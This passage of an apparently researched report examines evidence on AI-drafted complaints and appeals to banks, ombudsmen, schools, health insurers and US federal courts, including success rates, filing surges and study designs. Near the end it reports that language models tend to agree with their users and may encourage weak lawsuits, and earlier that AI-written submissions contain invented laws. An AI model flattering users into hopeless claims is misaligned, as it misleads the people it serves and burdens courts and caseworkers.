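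The volunteers' ratings tracked real decisions only loosely. The volunteers had no account records to check, no company policy to follow and no money to lose. A handler who can see on a screen that the wages arrived a day late depends less on how well the complaint is written. The experiments also covered only monetary relief, while the firms' records include other kinds.

Editing had a much larger effect when volunteers were told to focus on how a complaint was written. In an experiment that appears in the 2025 version of the paper, Shin and colleagues asked 400 people with experience in finance to rate each complaint's clarity or professionalism before deciding on compensation, and to use that quality as their main criterion. The effect of editing was 1.01 points, three times as large as in the published experiments. Editing would presumably have a smaller effect at a firm that trains its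 staff to look for dates and amounts than at one that lets them go by impressions.

The results may also differ for longer complaints. The 20 originals were the shortest in a pool of 150, after the researchers excluded any that seemed to come from legal experts. Editing may help a rambling three-page complaint more, or it may make no difference because the handler gives up on both versions.

Even a large effect at real firms would not show that AI improved their decisions. The firms were ruling on complaints against themselves, so the extra relief may have corrected real mistakes or only placated complainants who seemed likely to cause trouble.

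The advantage may not last. The records end in March 2024, when fewer than one complaint in ten reached the detector's threshold and firms had little reason to change how they read them. Under the signalling model, handlers may give less credit for polished writing once everyone can produce it. Shin and colleagues also warn that firms may discount complaints because AI wrote them, since people tend to think less of a sender's concerns when they know AI helped. They could not tell whether this had begun, because the public records do not identify the handler. If they are right about negative selection, such discounting would mainly hurt customers who already struggled to get relief. This is one reason they would prefer that regulators offer drafting help and audit firms' responses.

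In their first two experiments, ChatGPT had edited about three-quarters of the complaints each volunteer read, and the edited ones still scored higher, so polish can evidently be common without losing its effect straight away. But the volunteers read only five complaints each and never found out which were true, so they could not learn that polish was a poor guide to the truth.

### Ombudsmen receive the longer version

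More recent experience comes from ombudsmen, independent offices that take up complaints an organisation has failed to settle. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service does this free for customers of banks, insurers and other financial firms. An investigator gives both sides an initial assessment, and either side can ask for an ombudsman's final decision if it disagrees.

In evidence to a regulator's review of AI, the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) estimated that AI had probably contributed to up to 35% of replies to initial assessments. The estimate comes from a small early sample, and the share among first complaints may differ. Staff found some of the AI-assisted replies coherent and well structured. The service also expects AI to help people who struggle with written English or with organising their thoughts, if they use it well.

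Other submissions were very long, incoherent or full of invented laws and past decisions. In some types of case, the service also found that heavy use of AI was associated with more entrenched positions and more requests for a final decision. A chatbot may encourage people to keep arguing, but people determined to keep arguing may also be more likely to use one. Either way, caseworkers have to check the reply's claims. The most extreme examples came from paid representatives, who may take up to 30% of a customer's award. Some sent about 200 pages, with multiple errors, in response to a provisional decision of six to eight pages.

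In the experiments, ChatGPT restyled a short complaint and was supposed to leave the facts unchanged. People complaining to the service also use AI to find arguments and law, and they and their representatives don't always check the results. Both uses can be common at once. One bank customer may get a refund more easily with a tidied complaint, while another submits 40 pages of irrelevant law that slow down the queue for everyone. The service did not say whether AI-assisted complaints succeed more or less often than others.

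Financial ombudsmen in Australia and South Africa describe similar problems. Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia’s financial complaints system* quotes a spokesperson for the Australian Financial Complaints Authority on inaccurate, generic or legally irrelevant material in AI-generated complaints. Wagiet's *AI-generated complaints creating new challenges for financial ombuds in South Africa* (2026) reports that complaints often refer to information that looks factual but is wrong or invented.

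### Is AI behind the rise in complaints?

Many complaint bodies are busier than they were, but the figures only partly support an entry effect.

New complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service fell from 68,400 between October and December 2024 to 47,300 in the same months of 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FOS publishes quarterly complaints data* (2026), even though the service was seeing more AI use. The likely reason is a new fee, which seems to have outweighed any increase in complaints from AI-assisted drafting. Professional representatives now pay £250 for each case after their first ten in a financial year, according to Credit Connect's *FOS complaints hit a two year low following overhaul of rules* (2026), and the service credits the new rules with better-evidenced complaints.

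England's Housing Ombudsman, which handles disputes between residents and social landlords, has seen the opposite. It accepted 2,253 cases for investigation in 2020–21 and expected more than 13,000 in 2025–26. In autumn 2025, the ombudsman, Richard Blakeway, wrote in *Housing Today* that referrals had increased sharply that August, and he mentioned reports that residents might be using AI to escalate complaints. But the Housing Ombudsman's *Business Plan 2026-27* (2026) forecasts a further 60% rise without listing AI among the causes. It cites past growth, higher standards for landlords, more complaints reaching the second stage of landlords' own procedures and a small one-off effect from faster processing.

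Complaints about English councils rose by 33% in 2025–26, to 27,625, after a 16% rise the year before. In *What are people complaining about?*, the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, Amerdeep Clarke, blames a growing gap between what residents expect and what they get. Cases where the council had already dealt with the matter properly rose by 20%, more slowly than complaints as a whole. This hints that easier drafting did not mainly bring in weak complaints, though a complaint can be weak in other ways.

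The Property Ombudsman, which covers letting and estate agents, recorded 58% more complaints between November 2025 and February 2026 than a year earlier. It attributes the rise to greater awareness of tenants' rights, according to Property118's *Renters' Rights Act is already driving a surge in tenant complaints*.

In a similar case, requests for official information to UK government bodies rose from just under 15,000 a quarter in 2022 to more than 24,000 in 2025. Lawyers at Sharpe Pritchard, writing in Local Government Lawyer, suspect a link with AI but acknowledge that nobody knows what proportion of the requests were written with it.

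An office could roughly measure the entry effect by asking on the complaint form whether the person would have complained without a chatbot, though the answers would not be very reliable.

### Schools and their longer letters

Headteachers in England are more willing to blame AI for the rise in complaints. Schools Week's *Huge rise in parent complaints driven by AI, headteachers warn* cites a Teacher Tapp poll in which 61% of heads had noticed AI in complaints they received. Solicitors Journal's *Parental complaints contributing to staff turnover* reports a separate survey by Browne Jacobson, a law firm that sells advice on such disputes. In that survey, 45% of school leaders reported an increase in complaints that seemed AI-generated or AI-enhanced, and 90% said parents were escalating complaints faster than two years before.

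These are impressions, and people notice a chatbot's writing most easily when it is bad or long. In the US, *Schools Are Fielding Complaints Generated by AI. How You Can Tell* (Prothero, 2025) reports a nationally representative survey in which only 6% of educators were certain they had received an AI-written complaint. The two countries may differ, but the questions were also different, since a head can notice what looks like AI without being certain of it.

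Even a few long complaints can be a heavy burden. One academy chief executive told Tes about a parent who sent a 45-page letter, with signs of AI and a lot of legalistic language, for a hearing on a pupil's permanent exclusion. The parent may have produced the letter in an evening, but school staff have to read it in full because one of its pages may contain a good point.

### What complaint offices ask people to do instead

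Most offices have responded with advice. In *Guidance on using AI to write your complaint*, Bradford Council promises to treat all complaints equally, however people write them, but says it prefers to hear from people in their own words. The Scottish Public Services Ombudsman (SPSO) warns in *Using AI* that chatbots can add law that does not apply in Scotland or change the focus of a complaint, and asks for shorter, clearer complaints. The Financial Ombudsman Service tells customers that inaccurate or irrelevant material may delay their case, and has given its case handlers new guidance. Its chief operating officer writes in *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints* (Harris, 2026) that AI will support investigators but people will still make the decisions.

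This advice suggests that polish may count for less with an ombudsman than it did with the banks. An investigator can ask what happened and request the documents, and has no reason to pay a complainant to go away. Some offices now even treat fluent prose as an obstacle. *Using AI to write complaints*, from Ombudsman WA in Western Australia, warns that staff who detect AI may ask the person to rewrite the complaint in their own words. It also gives people who still want to use a chatbot a prompt that asks for a simple, clear complaint in their own voice.

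## Do appeals written with AI overturn more refusals?

Services that write US health insurance appeals with AI report success rates of 70% to 85%. Some insurers reverse a far smaller share of refusals on appeal and others a larger share, so these figures don't show that the letters made a difference. A better argument for AI is that many people never appeal, and a tool that got more of them to try could lead to many reversals even if its letters were only average.

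### From refusal to outside review

An American health insurer can refuse to cover a treatment before or after the patient has it. It can deny prior authorization, which is the approval a doctor has to get before giving the treatment, or it can refuse to pay the claim afterward.

The insurer has 72 hours to decide an urgent internal appeal. *Independent Review Organization and Proton Therapy* recommends that appeals include medical details, published guidelines and any procedural mistakes the insurer made. If the appeal fails and the case goes to external review, the outside clinicians' ruling is binding.

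Few patients who lose an internal appeal request an external review. On HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace where people buy their own insurance, patients requested at least 5,881 external reviews in 2024, about 4% of the internal appeals they had lost. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, also cites a survey in which only 40% of consumers believed they had a right to an external review.

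An appeal success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which stage of appeal it covers. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance for older Americans, insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the prior-authorization refusals that patients appealed in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). The next stage is an independent reviewer, who sees only cases the insurer has refused twice and who reversed 3.0% of those refusals in 2022, according to the Commonwealth Fund.

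### How often do appeals succeed anyway?

HealthCare.gov insurers refused about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks in 2024. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of those refusals, or 0.3%, and insurers reversed about a third of the ones appealed. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (Lo, Long and colleagues, 2025) found that patients appealed 376,508 refusals in 2023 and insurers reversed 44% of them. The insurers that report vary from year to year, so the drop may not be real. Still, these figures show no sign that chatbots had caused a surge in appeals by 2024.

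Medicare Advantage patients appealed 11.5% of their refusals in 2024, up from 7.5% in 2019 but no higher than in 2023. Their chances of success depended heavily on the insurer, with Kaiser reversing 51% of appealed refusals and Centene 95.5%. KFF suggests the overall reversal rate is high because insurers may have been wrong to refuse, or because the first request may have lacked documents that the appeal supplied. If missing documents are the main problem, a tool that finds them will win appeals through a substance effect, regardless of how it writes.

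Appeals also had high success rates before language models existed. RAND's *Inside the Black Box of Managed Care Decisions* examined two health plans and found that patients won more than three-quarters of their appeals over care they had already received.

External reviewers in New York overturned 38% of insurance refusals in 2019 and 52.5% in 2025, the trend that looks most like an effect of AI. The figures come from a study of 51,394 reviews that closed between May 2019 and December 2025, reported in *Huge Rates of Insurance Denials Get Overturned by Independent Review Experts* (Clark, 2026).

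The researchers had no comparison group, and one of them, Ayesha Rahim, said that the kinds of cases reaching reviewers could explain the high rates. Reviewers overturned 78.4% of refusals of home health care, which implies that they overturned about 42% of all other refusals. Each ten-point increase in home health care's share of the caseload would raise the overall rate by about 3.6 points, even if the appeals were no better.

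The number of reviews also rose, from 4,128 in 2019 to 9,805 in 2025. The 2019 count seems to cover only the seven months from the end of May. If so, the annual rate grew by about half. If easier drafting had mainly brought in people with weak cases, the overturn rate should have fallen.

Insurers may have started refusing more claims that they should have paid. Healthcare Dive, covering the same study, notes that doctors and hospitals report more refusals as insurers adopt AI to review claims in bulk. If AI led insurers to wrongly refuse more claims, it could have raised the overturn rate even if no appeals were drafted with AI.

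### What the letter-writing services report

Claimable (2024), a Californian company that then charged $39.95 an appeal, announced that 80% of the appeals in its pilot had succeeded. IBTimes UK's *Claimable* later put the figure at 85%. By April 2026 it was about three in four, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*.

Counterforce Health, a non-profit in North Carolina, drafts appeals for free. In May 2025 its success rate was "over 50%", against 40% for appeals in general, according to GrepBeat's *Durham-Based Counterforce Health Uses AI to Appeal Insurance Claim Denials* (2025). Two months later the organisation told a local television station that the rate was 70%, according to George's *RTP-based company using AI to fight health insurance denials* (2025). The increase could be due to better letters, a different mix of cases or a different way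 of counting.

| Appeals | Period | Share that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HealthCare.gov plans, first appeal | 2023 | 44% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, first appeal | 2024 | about 34% |
| Medicare Advantage, first appeal over prior authorization | 2024 | 80.7% |
| New York external review, all cases | 2019–2025 | 46.7% |
| New York external review, home health care | 2019–2025 | 78.4% |
| Counterforce Health, own figure | July 2025 | 70% |
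| Claimable, own figure | April 2026 | about 75% |

A service could match these rates by choosing the right cases, without writing better letters. One that handled only home health care in New York would have won 78% of its external reviews with letters of ordinary quality, and one that handled only Centene's Medicare Advantage refusals could have reported a 95% success rate. Case selection can matter just as much within a narrow specialty. Becker's Payer Issues' *Health plans losing nearly half of cases that reach independent medical review* describes a four-state study in which reviewers overturned 7.3% of refusals of genetic tests for melanoma and 54.8% of those for ovarian cancer.

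Claimable chooses its cases. It launched with 60 treatments, mainly drugs for autoimmune disease and migraine, and its instructions to patients start with an eligibility check. It is selective because it limits its software to a curated set of studies, laws and past appeals, to keep it from inventing any, and each new condition takes work to add. As a result, its customers are not typical of people with refused claims.

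Persistence could produce a similar figure. Suppose that insurers reverse 44% of refusals at the first appeal, as HealthCare.gov plans did in 2023, and that everyone who loses goes on to an external review with New York's average success rate of 46.7%. The share who eventually win is

1 − (0.56 × 0.533) ≈ 0.70.

That is exactly Counterforce's figure. The true share would be lower, because people who lose first appeals have weaker cases on average than the few who now seek external review. But most patients stop after one refusal, so those whom a service persuades to continue will win more often than they would have on their own.

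Counterforce does help people continue their appeals. HealthWell Foundation's *When Insurance Companies Say “No”* (2026) describes case managers who edit letters, follow up on failed appeals, assist with external reviews, contact state legislators and sometimes take a patient's story to the media. Claimable sends some of its letters to executives, politicians and journalists as well as to the appeals department. Publicity may help overturn a refusal regardless of how the letter is written. *Health insurance denials reversed after media scrutiny* (LaGrone, 2026) describes Florida patients whose insurers reversed refusals of cancer treatment, surgery and medication after reporters started asking questions.

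How much better the services appear to do than average also depends on the baseline they choose. Claimable advertised its 80% success rate as 1.6 times the average, which implies an average of 50%. Neal Shah, Counterforce's co-founder, told the HealthWell Foundation that up to 75% of all appealed refusals succeed, which is higher than the rate his own organisation had reported.

The letters may still help. PYMNTS repeats an account from a clinical coordinator at a North Carolina rheumatology practice, who began getting same-day or next-day approvals after switching from manual appeals to Counterforce. This is slightly better evidence than a success rate alone, because the practice presumably had similar patients before and after the switch. But it is one person's experience, and it concerns speed more than the number of appeals won.

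### What a trial would need

The simplest trial would recruit patients who already want to appeal, gather the same documents for each, and randomly assign half to an AI-drafted letter and half to a standard template. Reviewers wouldn't know about the trial. Both groups would get the same follow-up, and neither would copy in a journalist. Any difference in reversals would then come from the letter, though a letter that included a new argument drawn from the documents would change the substance of the appeal as well as its presentation.

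If 44% of the template letters succeeded, the trial would need about 800 appeals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of seven percentage points. Thousands of people had already used Counterforce's website by July 2025, so a trial of this size looks feasible for an established service.

Measuring the entry effect would take a different trial, one that includes people who might never appeal. Researchers could offer the tool to a random half of patients soon after a refusal, then count reversals among all the patients, whether or not they appealed. They would need outcomes from the insurers, since patients who lost might be less likely to report back. A third group could receive only a list of the documents to send and where to send them, which would show how much of the benefit depends on AI.

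The researchers could offer help to some patients and not to others, and let everyone choose whether to use a free chatbot. This would require more patients, but the researchers wouldn't have to tell sick people not to use one, which would be hard to justify.

### More appeals or better letters?

Suppose that patients appeal 1% of refusals and win 44% of the time. AI could help by improving their letters, getting more of them to appeal, or both. The table shows the results if better letters add seven percentage points to the success rate, roughly the disputed estimate for bank complaints, and if new appeals are as strong as existing ones.

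| | Appeals per 100 refusals | Success rate | Reversals per 100 refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 1 | 44% | 0.44 |
| Better letters | 1 | 51% | 0.51 |
| Twice as many appeals | 2 | 44% | 0.88 |
| Both | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |

Better letters add 0.07 reversals per 100 refusals, while doubling the number of appeals adds 0.44, about six times as many. A 16% increase in appeals would add as many reversals as the better letters do. Even if the new appeals were much weaker than the old ones, doubling would still add more reversals than better letters as long as more than 7% of the new appeals succeeded.

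Based on 2024 figures for HealthCare.gov, doubling the number of appeals would reverse about 89,000 more refusals a year, while better appeal letters would reverse about 18,000 more. The gap is wider in Medicare Advantage, at roughly 380,000 compared with 33,000, because appeals there succeed so often.

But the doubling is an assumption, and many refusals are not worth appealing. Insurers on HealthCare.gov gave medical necessity as the reason for only 5% of in-network refusals in 2024. A quarter were for administrative reasons, such as duplicate claims, late claims or missing information. A doctor's office can often fix these by resubmitting the claim.

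People also appeal much more often than the count of claims suggests. In a Commonwealth Fund survey of working-age adults with private insurance, 21% said an insurer had refused to cover recommended care for them or someone in their household, and about half of this group had appealed. They were presumably thinking of refusals that mattered to them, not duplicate bills. If half of serious refusals already lead to an appeal, the number of these appeals can at most double.

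People who hadn't appealed said they were unsure whether they had the right to, whether it would make a difference and whom to contact. A chatbot can answer these questions without writing a letter, and a leaflet can answer them too. News coverage may also help. By November 2026, *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026) was telling *TIME* readers that they could use AI to contest denials.

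### Insurers and doctors are automating too

Patients who use a chatbot to appeal often face an insurer that also uses AI. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 93 large health insurers, in which 37% used AI for prior authorization and 44% for processing claims. Doctors and hospitals use AI to pull evidence from medical records, complete authorization requests, predict which refusals an appeal would overturn and draft the appeals.

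Insurers approve most requests, so Mello and colleagues think software could approve the clear ones immediately and leave staff more time for the rest. They also think better first requests would prevent some refusals, which helps a patient more than winning an appeal weeks later.

They worry most about refusals that AI contributes to. Many plans must have a medical professional review every refusal, but a reviewer who reads an AI summary first may already have an answer in mind. They want insurers to attest that people assess complex requests without such a summary.

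Software that predicts which appeals will succeed learns from insurers' past decisions. If an insurer has rarely reversed its refusals of a treatment, the software will advise doctors not to appeal. The insurer then has a reason to keep refusing, and patients with good cases never challenge the refusals.

Rogin, Mufson and Immell interviewed the law professor Jennifer Oliva, who fears that insurers could also use AI to pick out patients who are unlikely to appeal, or to live long enough to finish an appeal. She describes an arms race in which patients and doctors have fewer resources. The physician Robert Wachter expects much the same. "Their AI will deny our AI," he said, as quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Why prior authorization could become an AI ‘arms race’*.

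Making appeals easier to file could instead discourage wrongful refusals, a possibility that Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026) raises in its summary of related work by Mello and colleagues. But appeals would have to become much more common first. If patients appeal 1% of refusals and win 44% of those appeals, an insurer that wrongly refuses a $1,000 claim can expect to pay back $4.40, plus the cost of handling appeals. Doubling the number of appeals raises the expected repayment to $8.80. At Medicare Advantage's rates of appeal and success, it would be about $93, so the insurer would still keep most of the money.

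Mello and colleagues write that concrete evidence on how well these tools work is scarce. Stanford Health Policy notes that patients and researchers have no public data for judging whether AI makes insurance decisions better or worse.

### Parking fines, benefits and other official decisions

Automated appeals started with parking fines, before large language models. DoNotPay, a chatbot by the programmer Joshua Browder, asked drivers a fixed set of questions, such as whether the signs were visible, and turned the answers into a letter. Browder said in 2016 that it had overturned 160,000 of 250,000 tickets in London and New York, or 64%. Drivers with an obvious ground for appeal may have been the most likely to finish the questions, so his figure has the same weakness as the insurance services' rates. Still, it suggests that a simple form can help many people appeal without sophisticated prose.

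DoNotPay later expanded into other legal tasks and advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused it of making that claim without testing whether its output matched a human lawyer's, and without retaining lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. DoNotPay settled for $193,000 and had to notify past subscribers. The final order, from early 2025, bars it from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. The case did not establish how often DoNotPay's letters worked.

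UK tribunals have in recent years found for roughly two-thirds of the people who took a dispute over Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, to a hearing. The official rate does not separate AI-drafted appeals from others, so if a service won two-thirds of these cases, that would not show whether its drafting helped. The wording of the appeal form should also matter less at a hearing than in a case decided on documents alone, because the panel can ask the claimant questions such as how far she can walk.

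How much drafting can matter varies similarly in other kinds of appeal. Immigration judges often hear appellants in person and have to decide whether to believe them. Planning inspectors in England decide most appeals from written statements and a site visit, so a chatbot that finds the relevant local policy could make more difference there. The independent body that reviews student complaints in England and Wales can check whether a university followed its own procedures but can't overrule its academic judgement. A chatbot might therefore help a student appeal a mark by pointing out that the university missed a step, but not by defending the essay more eloquently.

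## What has AI drafting changed in the courts?

Almost twice as many people now sue in US federal courts without a lawyer as before ChatGPT, and AI is probably a large part of the reason. There is little sign that AI has made individual litigants more likely to win. Judges still dismiss most of these cases, and they seem to dismiss the ones that look AI-written slightly more often than the rest.

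A court complaint is the document that starts a lawsuit. The plaintiff uses it to tell the judge what happened, which law the defendant broke and what the court should do about it. Filing one in federal court costs $405 unless the court waives the fee.

### Who is suing without a lawyer?

For almost two decades, about 11% of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases, had a party without a lawyer. Shah and Levy found that the share was still 11.4% in fiscal 2023, which ended that September, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of these cases averaged 23,210 a year up to 2022 and reached 41,490 in 2025.

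Self-represented plaintiffs account for nearly all the new cases. Cases with a self-represented plaintiff averaged 19,705 a year from 2015 to 2022 and reached 39,167 in 2025, while cases with a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896. This difference would make sense if AI has made it easier to start a lawsuit, because defendants end up in court whether or not they use AI.

Shah and Levy also divided case types into two groups by how often people represented themselves before AI. The self-represented share rose sharply in the "simple" group, which includes civil rights, foreclosure and job discrimination, but barely moved in the "complex" group, which includes patents and product liability. A chatbot can help someone write a civil rights complaint, which is largely an account of what happened, but a patent case needs expert witnesses and months of argument. All but six states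 recorded more self-represented filings in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

Shah and Levy ran Pangram, an AI-text detector, on 1,600 federal complaints, 200 from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, then 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. With only 200 complaints a year, the 2026 figure could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 24%. The complaints came from a public archive that relies on uploads from its users, many of them lawyers and journalists, so lawyers' complaints are over-represented. The sample shows that AI text is spreading through federal complaints, but not how many self-represented plaintiffs use it.

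### Why the counts differ

Two later papers measured the same rise with different data. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) counted only cases with a self-represented plaintiff. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) counted cases with any self-represented party in 89 of the 94 federal districts. It excluded four districts in US territories and one in Florida that had a large number of claims about military earplugs.

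| Count | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shah and Levy | about 11% (2005–2022) | 16.8% (2025) |
| Cohen-Sasson | 11.3% (2008 to November 2022) | 16.9% (December 2022 to September 2025) |
| Zhang and colleagues, court-office filing counts | 10.7% (2005–2022) | 16.8% (2025) |
| Zhang and colleagues, case-level records | 14.1% (2022) | 20.6% (2025) |

The case-level records give higher figures because they include transferred and reopened cases. The match between 16.8% and 16.9% is partly a coincidence, since one covers a single year and the other is an average over almost three. By the last quarter of fiscal 2025, Cohen-Sasson's measure had reached 22.3%.

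The papers also seem to disagree about whether lawyers are losing work. Shah and Levy find that the number of cases with lawyers on both sides is essentially flat. Cohen-Sasson finds that filings by lawyers fell 3%, while Zhang and colleagues find that they have risen 21% since 2022 but fallen 3% since 2019. The answer depends mostly on the starting year. Household spending on legal services was 12% above its earlier trend in 2025, so people have not generally stopped hiring lawyers. Many of the new plaintiffs would probably not have sued at all without AI.

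### Is AI the cause?

Everyone got access to ChatGPT at about the same time, so there is no natural comparison group without it. Zhang and colleagues use prisoners instead. By 2025, self-representation had risen by 6.6 percentage points more among other litigants than among prisoners in the same districts, or 5.7 points after adjusting for earlier trends. The comparison rules out causes that affect everyone who uses a given court, such as a change in how clerks record cases.

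But prisoners are an awkward comparison group. They already file about 90% of their petitions without lawyers, so that share has little room to rise. They are also largely sheltered from events that might lead other people to sue, such as losing a job or falling into debt.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy neglect causes like these. It notes that filings began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT, as household debt was growing. It adds that the biggest jump came in 2025, when the Trump administration was cutting back federal enforcement of consumer and civil rights law and leaving people to bring their own cases.

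The debt explanation doesn't fit very well. Creditors sue people who fall behind on their debts, which should produce more self-represented defendants, but there are fewer. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver also fell, from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% after, according to Cohen-Sasson. That share should have risen if hardship were bringing people to court.

The retreat from enforcement is harder to rule out as an explanation. Civil rights cases are among those that grew most, and the timing fits, since the relative increase that Zhang and colleagues measure rose from 1.5 points in 2024 to 6.6 in 2025. A gradual spread of chatbots could produce the same pattern, and the retreat from enforcement does not explain the growth in 2024, but some of the 2025 jump could easily be political.

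Immigration cases are a clear example of growth without AI. Detainees challenging their detention dominated these cases in 2025, after a surge in enforcement. Based on Zhang and colleagues' figures, self-represented immigration cases were roughly 2,000 a year above their earlier average, which would be about a tenth of the whole increase.

In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts argues that nobody has shown whether AI is driving litigation that would not otherwise have come to court. He is right that this is unproven. But AI probably played a substantial part in the rise in pro se filings, because the rise is large, follows two decades of stability, and occurred among plaintiffs and in cases where drafting is most of the work.

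### More paper, similar results

A docket is a court's running list of the filings and orders in a case. By the spring of 2025, self-represented cases were adding 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. The average increase since ChatGPT's release was 64%.

Most of the 158% increase comes from a rise in the number of cases. Entries per case rose 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, with almost all of that increase in the simple case types. Entries per case also rose in cases with lawyers, from 18.2 to 22.5. Lawyers may be using AI to write more, or their opponents may be giving them more to answer. Either way, both sides are producing more for the judge to read, as the contest model predicts when drafting becomes easier for everyone.

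Yet the cases take no longer, and the share that end within 180 days has stayed within its pre-pandemic range. Shah and Levy don't know how the courts have managed this, though part of the answer must be that people in the courts are working through more documents. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (Kim, 2026) describes Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado who spends most days going through stacks of documents from people without lawyers and reads each one carefully.

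The results have changed little. These are Shah and Levy's figures for self-represented cases that ended within 180 days.

| Outcome | Before AI | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge dismissed the case | about 60% | 63% |
| Parties settled | about 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented side lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented side won | under 1% | under 1% |

Georgetown Law thinks the settlements and losses deserve more attention because they may mean that people are doing better. Dismissals and losses combined did fall slightly, from 79% to 76%. But a settlement can be worth a lot or almost nothing, and the records don't include the amounts. The table also leaves out cases that last longer than six months, in which the plaintiff has survived the early stages and good drafting might have had time to matter.

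The counts changed much more than the percentages. Settlements in these cases rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, and dismissals from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. Even if AI did not improve anyone's odds, more than twice as many people without lawyers now get a quick settlement. Outright victory was rare before AI drafting. ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* cites a University of Chicago study in which self-represented plaintiffs lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017.

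### Complaints that look AI-written

Shah and Levy compare all self-represented cases before and after ChatGPT. Cohen-Sasson tries to identify the AI-drafted complaints among 12,842 that self-represented plaintiffs filed between fiscal 2018 and 2025. The complaints come from civil rights cases and a catch-all category called "other statutory", the two areas with the largest increases.

Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint on three features of AI prose: sentences of similar length, words that language models overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Complaints were flagged if their average rank on the three was above the 75th percentile. Cohen-Sasson then subtracted the likely false alarms, estimated from complaints filed before ChatGPT, which left an increase of 13.9 percentage points among complaints that people wrote freely and 4.3 points among those on the courts' standard forms. The flagged share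 rose along with ChatGPT's user numbers, which suggests that the score detects AI use.

The flagged free-form complaints looked more like a lawyer's work. The typical one had 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the others. But among finished cases, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the rest. The flagged cases also ended more often before the defendant had answered (47.8% compared with 39.0%).

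There was no detectable difference in win rates, but with so few flagged cases, one would have been hard to detect. Only 47 flagged cases had ended in a clear judgment for one side, and the plaintiff had won three of them (6.4%). In the comparison group, plaintiffs had won 28 of 333 (8.4%), so one more win would have put the flagged group ahead.

Flagged complaints came more often from people who had not appeared in the sample before (79.4%, against 70.2% of the others), so frequent litigants who have taken up AI don't seem to account for them. Fee waivers were about as common in both groups, at 27.3% and 24.4%, and the difference could be chance. This measure therefore doesn't clearly show that AI is opening the courts to people who couldn't otherwise afford them.

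The gap in dismissals is less reliable than it looks, mainly because of timing. AI use grew over time, so the flagged complaints are more recent on average. A case from the summer of 2025 counts as finished only if it ended within months, and cases that end so quickly are mostly early dismissals. The flagged group would therefore show more dismissals even if AI made no difference. Shah and Levy avoid this problem by giving every case the same 180 days to finish. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that unfinished cases may distort the results. Comparing complaints from the same month would be a simple way to reduce the distortion.

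Neither study observed plaintiffs using AI. About 18% of the finished free-form cases since ChatGPT's release are flagged for AI use, about 14 percentage points above the earlier baseline, so perhaps a fifth of the flagged plaintiffs write that way without AI. If such plaintiffs already lost more often before 2022, the flag would reflect the type of plaintiff as well as AI use. The unflagged group must also include some AI users.

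Self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before ChatGPT and 6,423 after, so about 35% of the later filings are above the earlier average. That is far more than the 14% of free-form complaints flagged as AI-written. Either this method can't detect most AI help, or something else brought in many of the new plaintiffs. The first is quite plausible, since a chatbot can lead someone to sue by telling them they have a case, even if it drafts none of the complaint.

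### How the average can fall when everyone gains

Suppose that before AI, 400 people file lawsuits. Half have strong cases, which succeed 40% of the time, and half have weak ones, which succeed 10% of the time. AI then raises the success rates to 45% for strong cases and 12% for weak ones, and leads another 400 people with weak cases to file.

| | Strong cases | Weak cases | All cases | Success rate |
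| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 80 of 200 succeed | 20 of 200 succeed | 100 of 400 | 25% |
| After AI | 90 of 200 succeed | 72 of 600 succeed | 162 of 800 | 20% |

AI has helped every plaintiff here, and 62 more people succeed, but the success rate has dropped by five percentage points. Better drafting for the original 400 plaintiffs accounts for 14 of the extra successes, and the newcomers account for the other 48.

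Comparing AI users with everyone else can be even more misleading. Suppose half the original plaintiffs, strong and weak alike, carry on without AI. They still succeed 25% of the time. The AI users are now 100 people with strong cases and 500 with weak ones, and 105 of them (17.5%) succeed. AI appears to have lowered its users' success rate by 7.5 percentage points, even though it helped all of them. Cohen-Sasson's gap in dismissals happens to be the same size.

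There are good reasons to expect AI drafting to bring weaker cases to court. In an interview with Law360 Pulse, Cohen-Sasson describes two filters that used to keep such cases out. Writing a complaint took enough work that some people would do it only if they were confident of their case, and lawyers advised people against filing weak ones. A chatbot removes that work and may encourage people whom a lawyer would have discouraged, since language models tend to agree with their users.

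It is unclear whether weaker cases have come in. Shah and Levy see no marked change in quality, but they infer quality from outcomes. The mix of outcomes could have stayed steady because the new cases are as good as the old ones, or because better drafting has made up for weaker claims. To find out, lawyers could grade the underlying claims in a sample of complaints from before and after ChatGPT, using neutral summaries so that the prose didn't reveal the date.

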